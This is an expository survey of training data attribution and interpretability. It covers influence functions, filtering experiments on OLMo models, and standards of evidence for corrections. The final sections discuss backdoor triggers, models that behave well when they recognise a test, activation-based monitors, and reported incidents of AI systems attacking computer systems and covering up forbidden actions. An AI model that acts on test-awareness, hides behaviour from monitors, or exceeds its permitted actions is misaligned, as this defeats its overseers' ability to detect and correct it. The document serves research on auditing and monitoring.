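Influence estimates always add up, because the formula is a sum over the examples in $S$. Heo and colleagues point out that this comes from the approximation and isn't true of retraining itself. They propose adding a term for each pair of examples. If $u_S = H^{-1}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i$ and $H_f$ is the curvature of $f$, their extra term is

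$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^{\top} H_f\, u_S.$$

Suppose ten identical examples each have a score of −1, meaning that removing any one should lower the harmful behaviour by 1. Adding the scores predicts that removing all ten will lower it by 10. If a correction for interactions between examples adds 0.05 for each of the 10 × 10 pairs (including each example paired with itself), the predicted change becomes −10 + 5 = −5. The benefit of removing similar examples therefore grows more slowly than the number removed.

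Across six combinations of datasets and small models, this correction predicted the order of actual retraining effects much better than the plain sum did. But it still relies on the slope and curvature at the current weights, which won't show the effect of removing both copies if the behaviour stays exactly the same until the last copy is gone.

Adding up the influence estimates for individual examples can be useful when the engineer only needs to rank groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups correlated well on real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off. They showed that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

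A recent experiment shows how redundant bad examples can be. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They then retrained it without a fifth of the examples, with 12 runs for each way of choosing that fifth. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

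So the scores were informative, but acting on them achieved little. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all of it. An engineer fine-tuning only on bad advice could therefore delete 95% of it and see no improvement. Paulo and colleagues also found that the most influential examples differed from model to model, so scores computed on a small model may be a poor guide for a larger one.

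### Finding the responsible documents

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many benchmarks instead test whether a method can find examples that researchers already know are relevant. In one of DATE-LM's tests, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They made the test harder by adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests.

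The table shows how well several methods ranked the unsafe examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. The first two methods are classifiers that use only the text. The others compare activations or gradients from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
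| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (adjusted gradients) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |

The methods that used the model's activations or gradients often flagged refusals of toxic requests as toxic examples. This could make a correction backfire, because an engineer who removed the top-ranked examples would also remove some that teach the model to refuse. In a follow-up without this complication, Jiao and colleagues retrained the model without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, and it became safer.

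No method was best at every task. Gradient similarity did slightly worse than random selection at choosing fine-tuning data on all three tests, despite needing 11 times as much computation. But it was among the best at tracing facts to their sources after the researchers changed names in the documents so that the sources could no longer be found just by matching words.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods. Their rankings agreed moderately when the methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients, but agreed little when they used different kinds. The engineer's choice of method therefore largely determines which examples he would delete.

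In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues tried to find out why such methods fail. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as that a new function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, they measured how many of those documents a method ranked in its top $N$.

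TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. The share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the relevant documents contained the invented names.

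Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way these methods combine tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to give the key token a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient for that token is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. The better the model knows the fact, the less credit the documents that taught it get.

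They therefore switched to log-odds gradients and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, mixed with distracting ones, simple gradient matching found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using only log-odds gradients raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average by 35 to 72 percentage points.

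These results measure how well a method finds documents that state a fact, not how well it predicts the effect of removing them. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so a method that perfectly estimated the effect of each single removal would score all 50 near zero. Yu and colleagues tested removal on another dataset by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the largest deletion, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 8% using standard TRAK scores and by 40% using log-odds gradients. For EK-FAC, the two changes increased the fall from 30% to 46%. Every answer in their own benchmark was a single token, so the gains may be smaller for behaviours that appear only over a long answer.

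### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The best test of removal in an ordinary model concerns a behaviour that nobody had planted in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 released intermediate versions of the model as well as the final one, and it argues that open systems like this let researchers test which training choices caused a behaviour.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared a model before and after preference training, in which the model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when they came with an instruction about length or format. For one request with a formatting instruction, the share of answers that complied rose from 0% to 95%.

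To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. They ran both versions' answers through the earlier model and recorded the average activation $h$ in layer 20. The behaviour vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150} \big[h(\text{harmful answer}_k) - h(\text{refusal}_k)\big].$$

Each training pair $j$ has a similar vector and a score:

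$$d_j = h(\text{accepted}_j) - h(\text{rejected}_j), \qquad \text{score}_j = \frac{v \cdot d_j}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}.$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Preference training pushes the model from the rejected answer towards the accepted one, so a high-scoring pair pushes it in roughly the direction its behaviour changed. The researchers call $v$ a probe, although they computed it by averaging, whereas the triage researchers trained a classifier. Steering the earlier model along $v$ also made it comply more often, again mainly when the request included a formatting instruction.

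In the highest-scoring pairs, the request was harmful or sexually explicit, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models, used GPT-4o to grade them, and accepted the one with the highest grade. These pairs may have got into the data because a grader that gives a lot of weight to following instructions could easily give a higher grade to an answer that complies.

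Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the preference training, starting from the earlier version each time. They tested each resulting model on 120 other requests taken from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the 378,000, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%. Removing every pair with an answer from any of the four worst source models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

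### Gradients, judges and random removal

Xiao and Aranguri compared their activation-matching scores with random removal and two other rankings. One used LESS, a gradient method, adapted to preference training. For the other, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of each answer, and pairs were ranked by the difference in toxicity between the accepted and rejected answers. All three rankings reduced the harmful behaviour. Activation matching did best with 30,000 pairs removed, but LESS and the GPT-5-mini ranking did better with the smallest removals.

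Scoring the whole dataset took about $30 of computing with activation matching, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests. For that search, the researchers started with 8,000 harmful requests and generated 100 answers to each from each version of the model, both with and without formatting instructions. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. The judge scored 756,000 answers for $500, so scoring 3.2 million at the same price would cost about $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, so activation matching is still cheaper than the gradient method, but the judge didn't need them. For a company investigating one behaviour from scratch, the judge could be the cheapest of the three.

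The side effects were small. Removing pairs didn't noticeably affect the model's ability to do mathematics or follow instructions. Swapping labels slightly lowered its mathematics score, and both changes made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### What the scores contributed

Xiao and Aranguri used the scores of individual examples to choose which sources to drop, so the 84% reduction doesn't show that the engineer could skip the scoring. For each ranking, they calculated the share of each source model's accepted answers that came from the top 3,000 pairs and picked the four models with the highest shares. Each ranking picked out a different four. The most effective four came from a variant that compared each pair with the 150 requests separately instead of with their average.

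The cut by source probably also removed much more data. If all 20 models had supplied answers equally often, and the two answers in each pair came from different models, the share of pairs with no answer from the four would be

$$\frac{16}{20} \times \frac{15}{19} \approx 0.63.$$

The researchers would then have removed about 37% of the pairs, or 139,000, more than four times as many as when they removed individual pairs. Some of the extra reduction may have come simply from less preference training. Dropping four random source models would help show how much the choice of models mattered, but the researchers describe only dropping models chosen by rankings.

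Label swapping removes examples that reward compliance, but also adds 30,000 that mostly reward refusal. These new examples might have reduced the behaviour even if the original pairs had not contributed to it. The 63% from plain removal is therefore better evidence that those pairs helped to cause the problem, although swapping may be the better correction.

The scores narrowed 378,000 training examples to a group worth testing. They only measure how similar two changes in activation are, so it took retraining to show that removing the group worked. The judge's success also suggests that an engineer who knows which behaviour to look for can make a lot of progress by reading the pairs.

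### Behaviours that survive filtering

A similar experiment on OLMo 3 was much less successful. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked highest, then retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

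About 0.2% of the documents contained wording close to "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the documents didn't reduce how often the model produced it. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared.

They suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours as part of a general assistant character, and that fine-tuning on almost any helpful examples brings that character out. If so, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible. Refusing harmful requests was the exception, because filtering did reduce it and coding problems alone didn't produce it. This fits the success on OLMo 2, where the behaviour also involved refusal.

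To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each time, they removed 6,000 examples, retrained the model and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.

| Ranking | Risky advice removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
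| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than activation matching did, yet left twice as much misalignment. The judge performed best by a wide margin, but risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. A judge would have more trouble with examples that look harmless.

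Changing how a model learns from its training data may work better than removing examples when a trait is spread widely through the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to 5% of a model's training data, then tried to keep the model from learning them. For broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than other methods. One of those methods was to train with a prompt that asks for the trait and leave the prompt out afterwards, so that the model associates the trait with the prompt.

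Their method can also identify problems before training. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of this research, reports that the method's predictions explained 90% of the variation in what preference training taught the models. The researchers found that training would make a model invent web links and flatter users who had nonsensical theories about physics, but they could only partly prevent either behaviour.

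### Explanation and pretraining decisions

Deleting the blamed examples and retraining is practical for preference training, which is a short final stage. Pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, is far too expensive to repeat every time researchers suspect some of the data. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, November 2026) argues that at this stage attribution's "distinctive utility is explanation". A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. But if researchers use the ranking to identify a property that makes documents useful or harmful, they can test that property on new data and then filter for it without computing more attributions.

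They also argue that an example's past contribution can differ from its future value. A document that taught a model basic arithmetic may add nothing once the model knows it, while a harder text may become useful only then. Removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture are also different interventions, so evidence about one doesn't justify another.

Coalson and colleagues studied toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers found that high scores came from common words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as from toxic passages. They then scored small clusters of tokens and penalised the model for learning the toxic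 ones, which made up about 2% of all tokens. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level in models with up to a billion parameters.

That is good evidence that asking why a removal failed is useful. It doesn't yet support the broader claim about reusable criteria, because the larger models trained on the same text. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a classifier of toxic tokens that needs little compute might do as well once the compute used for attribution is counted. They report no new experiments, but say they would be proved wrong if criteria found through attribution failed to beat simpler filters on new data with the same total compute.

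The OLMo 2 case suggests one such criterion. A developer could search any preference dataset for pairs in which the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire also found such pairs in Dolci, a later dataset for the OLMo models, and many of their requests presented the harmful task as fiction.

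## What evidence justifies acting on an interpretability output

The engineer can now get scores for components, features and training examples, but he has to decide how much evidence he needs before acting on one. Two standards proposed in 2026 help with that decision, although neither was designed to approve or reject a particular correction. In May, Orgad and colleagues argued that people should judge interpretability research by what it enables them to do. In July, Sarpong and Commey published a checklist for reporting feature attributions.

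### Judging research by its uses

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it guides decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal other than interpretability itself, such as accuracy or safety. They rate research on concreteness, which is how precisely it describes an action, and validation, which is how much evidence there is that the action works. "Could inform safety research" scores low on concreteness, and exact instructions score high. A paper that proposes something very specific that nobody has tried can score high on concreteness and low on validation.

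Their checklist for researchers has six steps: choose a specific problem, decide who will use the result, propose an action, try it, test it on large models and real data, and judge it by practical measures. Those measures are whether the method beats standard remedies such as prompting and fine-tuning, works across models and settings, leaves other abilities intact, and gives explanations that are useful to their intended audience. They call comparing interpretability methods only with each other "grading on a curve".

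Requiring an interpretability method to beat prompting and fine-tuning makes sense for the engineer, who wants correct refund answers and doesn't mind how he gets them. But the comparison has to cover everything he needs. Prompting beat SAE steering at introducing a topic, but no prompt can remove a customer's email address from weights that the company publishes. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on good examples seemed to repair it completely until researchers tried prompts that resembled the bad training data.

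A bigger gap in the idea of validation is that an action can work even if the finding that inspired it is wrong. Orgad and colleagues include ROME among their examples of research that scores high on both scales, and ROME does insert new facts. But its success doesn't support the tracing results behind it, which Hase and colleagues found to be almost useless for choosing where to edit a given fact.

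Orgad and colleagues' "specificity" criterion would catch this, because under it they ask whether the chosen component explains the behaviour better than alternatives would. Their final checklist includes only the other half of the criterion, that unrelated abilities should stay the same. A researcher could therefore complete all six steps without trying a different component.

Orgad and colleagues also answer several objections. The computer scientist David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody knows in advance which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that such research is valuable, and say only that the field will have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings make possible. Other researchers think safety is the only goal that should count, and some worry that better interpretability will also help developers build more capable models. Orgad and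 colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes performance. Some people doubt that interpretability can be useful at all. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence of beating the alternatives, but reply that the field is young and that some methods already work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar position a few months earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that matter most today, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and complicated environments. The team now checks its progress on "proxy tasks" with measurable results, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods and trying more complex ones only after those fail.

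### Reporting how someone computed an attribution

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is meant to let another researcher reproduce an attribution and decide whether it suits the question. The first few items cover the exact output the scores explain, what counts as a feature, and the reference point. Others cover how the method treats absent features, how it samples or approximates, and which mathematical conditions it satisfies. The last three are for evidence: a sanity check, a measure of accuracy or stability, and a list of known problems that might apply.

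One sanity check is to replace the model's weights with random ones and compute the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they can't reflect what the model learned.

Their worked example is a credit model with 14 features that predicts the probability of default. The report gives the reference group (1,000 training records), states that the SHAP values are exact, and gives a low error for predicting the effects of small random changes to the input. It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect.

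A lender that followed this checklist would have to disclose the choice that changed the card balance's score from −3 to +12 in the earlier example. That would be an improvement, but the lender could complete every item and still send a useless letter, because no item covers which changes the applicant can make or whether any would get her approved. The error measure in the worked example applies to small changes, and she may need a large one. Sarpong and Commey say that nobody can read an attribution as a causal effect on the world without a separate causal model.

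The checklist is a proposal and excludes attributions to components inside a model, but much of it would easily apply to them. OpenAI's feature scores also depend on a choice of output (the bad answer compared with a good one), a reference point (the feature's average over many prompts) and an approximation (a single gradient). An engineer who gets different shortlists from two methods should compare these choices before deciding that the methods disagree.

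### Six claims behind a correction

An engineer can learn what a score means from a complete report, but to justify a correction he also has to establish facts that the score doesn't contain. The table lists them in logical order, with a test for each.

| Claim | Test | When he needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The component affects the output | Change it and compare the answers | To continue after a first trial |
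| It does so more than a random target would | Make the same change, at the same strength, to random targets | To credit the attribution |
| The effect holds on new, realistic inputs | Use inputs that played no part in choosing the component or the strength | Before release |
| The side effects are acceptable | Test unrelated tasks as well | Before release |
| Simpler remedies do worse | Put a new prompt and fine-tuning through the same tests | Before release |
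| The correction survives further training | Train the corrected model and repeat the tests | Before a change he can't retest or undo |

The matched random control is unusual because it tests the attribution more than the correction. If steering along a random direction fixes the refund answers, keeps fixing them on new prompts and does no harm elsewhere, the engineer can use it, but he can't say that the attribution found the cause. Failing this test is still a warning about the correction, because a correction that works only by disturbing the model could easily stop working when the prompts change.

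Side effects take more testing than people tend to expect. Suppose the model has 100,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 are about refunds, and it gives wrong advice in 300 of those. A correction that fixes half of them prevents 150 errors. If it also spoils 0.2% of the other 99,000 conversations, it causes 198 new ones. To break even, it has to spoil fewer than about 0.15%. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no new errors in $n$ test conversations is

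$$(1-q)^n.$$

For $q = 0.0015$, this falls to 5% at about $n = 2{,}000$. So the engineer needs roughly 2,000 unrelated conversations with no new errors before he can be fairly confident that the correction does more good than harm, even if all errors are equally serious. Many of the steering studies tested far fewer.

The best order of work differs from the logical order. A new prompt takes minutes to write, so it makes sense to follow Nanda's advice and try one before looking inside the model. If it works well enough, the engineer can stop there.

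Misalignment gradually returned when researchers kept training a model they had corrected, but the criteria that Orgad and colleagues set out don't include whether a correction persists after further training. A company that controls its model doesn't have to prove that a correction will last, because it can repeat the tests after each round of training and fix the model again if necessary. If it publishes the weights, it can't do this for the copies other people train.

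### Trials, releases and changes that nobody can undo

An engineer can run a first trial on a private copy of the model without first establishing any of the six claims, because no customer sees the result and the engineer can delete the copy. A weak attribution is enough reason to run such a trial, and the trial itself tests the first two claims.

The bar rises when mistakes affect people. Suppose a correction has probability $p$ of working, in which case it brings a benefit $B$. Otherwise it does harm $C$. It is worth releasing if $pB > (1-p)C$, or

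$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If the benefit over a year is 10 and the harm over a year is 90, the engineer should be at least 90% sure. But if he would notice a failure within a month and switch the correction off, the harm is only a twelfth as large, or 7.5, and the threshold drops to 7.5/17.5, or about 43%. Being able to undo a change lowers the threshold only if he would notice the failure. A correction that makes the model slightly worse at something nobody measures could run for the whole year.

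Steering is easy to reverse, and so is an edit if the company keeps the old weights. A claim to have erased someone's data from published weights is much harder to take back, because anyone may have a copy of the weights. Before releasing them, the company needs evidence from training the model further and trying to recover the data.

It also matters who is harmed if the output is wrong. If a lender advises a rejected applicant to take a job in an expensive city and she is rejected again, the lender loses little, but she may have given up her home. A lender that considers only its own losses when deciding how much evidence to require will require too little.

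Waiting can also be risky. A model that misses emergencies does harm every day that nobody corrects it, which increases $B$ and lowers the threshold. However, this is a reason to act quickly on the remedy with the best evidence, which could be a new prompt or a human reviewer rather than a fix based on the interpretability output.

### What an attribution adds if tests are necessary anyway

If a correction has to pass all these tests, the engineer might wonder why he needs attributions. He could choose components however he liked and keep the corrections that passed.

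The trouble is that there are too many candidates. Suppose an SAE has 2,000,000 features and changing any of 200 would correct the behaviour. A random shortlist of 100 contains

$$100 \times \frac{200}{2{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$$

of them on average, so 99 out of 100 such lists contain none at all. If he tested features at random, he would have to try about 10,000 before finding one that works. If an attribution method gives him a shortlist of 100 with ten that work, he needs about nine tries on average, even though 90% of the list is wrong.

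A good shortlist also makes the test results more believable. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless feature and always passes a useful one. From the attribution shortlist, ten useful features pass along with four or five useless ones, so a feature that passes has about a 69% chance of being useful. Among 10,000 random features, one useful feature passes along with about 500 useless ones, so a feature that passes has only about a 0.2% chance of being useful, and the engineer has to test hundreds of features again. Attribution is therefore still useful when tests are available, because the tests are much more informative when there was already some reason to suspect the feature.

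This defence works only when there are many candidates and few of them work. GPT-J has 28 layers, and ROME could insert a fact at nearly all the ones Hase and colleagues tried, so there was little for tracing to narrow down. Even a mediocre ranking of the training data may be worth having when each test means retraining a model, because it could save more compute than it uses.

A random list is also too weak a baseline for a search method. The engineer could search the features' labels, compare activations before and after fine-tuning, or have a language model read the training data. About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues shortlisted from labels and changes in activation caused misalignment, so a decent shortlist doesn't require attribution. A better comparison would count the useful candidates each method finds with the same total resources.

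Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have a similar search problem. They look for transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, pick out SAE features active in them, and use those features to monitor other transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

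In one experiment, researchers averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. If 100 features are active on each token of a 500-token answer, an ordinary SAE produces 50,000 activations to look through and the averaged version produces about 100. The researchers trained both versions on a small Qwen model and compared them on an exchange in which an assistant wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

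A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn, but they were worse for picking a turn out of ten, with 74% success compared with 95%. These scores only measure how well the features describe a turn, so an engineer would still have to steer with the features to learn whether they affect the answers.

### Behaviour that tests can't reach

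The search argument holds only if the engineer can see the behaviour and measure whether it stops. Some of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers are too rare to observe and measure, or appear only when nobody is testing.

If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, it takes about three million realistic test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Testing may never find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a list of 10,000, there are $10^{20}$ possible triggers. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal how it behaves otherwise.

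Orgad and colleagues doubt that examining only a model's outputs is enough to audit it for backdoors or to credibly claim that it can't deceive people. They argue that alignment can't be fully established without interpretability. On this view, explanations provide evidence that testing can't, in addition to narrowing a search.

This is a good reason to want reliable explanations, but it doesn't show that the ones we have are reliable. We usually check an explanation by intervening and seeing whether the predicted behaviour appears or stops, which we can't do when nobody can produce the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that showing the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models with public weights.

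*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the method could produce text that encodes the activation but misleads a human reader.

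The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Its descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so in its answer. They then looked for support from independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

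Planting a problem in a model and seeing whether a tool finds it is probably the best check available. But a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, just as LACUNA's planted data may not resemble what ordinary models memorise. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they all use the same activations and could make the same mistake.

Positive findings are also easier to test than negative ones. If a tool identifies a phrase as a possible trigger for bad behaviour, researchers can type the phrase and see what the model does, but if the tool finds nothing, they have nothing to try. An explanation backed by fairly weak evidence can therefore justify further investigation or a delayed release, since the worst result is some wasted time. Using an explanation to declare a model safe requires much stronger evidence, which is hardest to get for that use.

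Attributions can also mislead when someone has a reason to hide the behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe research showing that a developer can train a model that discriminates against real people but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent. These methods query the model with artificial inputs, which the model can learn to treat differently. Methods that read activations don't have this exact weakness, but they may have an equivalent.

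### How Anthropic uses these tools

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

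Anthropic already runs production monitors based on the model's internal activity. According to Lindsey, they can catch problems that reading the text would miss, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Monitoring seems like the right role for interpretability outputs. Like the alarm suggested for medical triage, a monitor only has to detect a problem, although it must keep doing so after the model changes. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, and a monitor catches 99% of cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one real one. A team of reviewers could check these alarms, but they would be a poor basis for shutting conversations down automatically.

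Lindsey's team also investigates incidents, including cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explanations are easier to check for these incidents than in the search for unknown dangers, because the behaviour has already occurred. If the explanation is that an instruction in the prompt caused the behaviour, investigators can delete the instruction, rerun the task many times and count how often the behaviour recurs.
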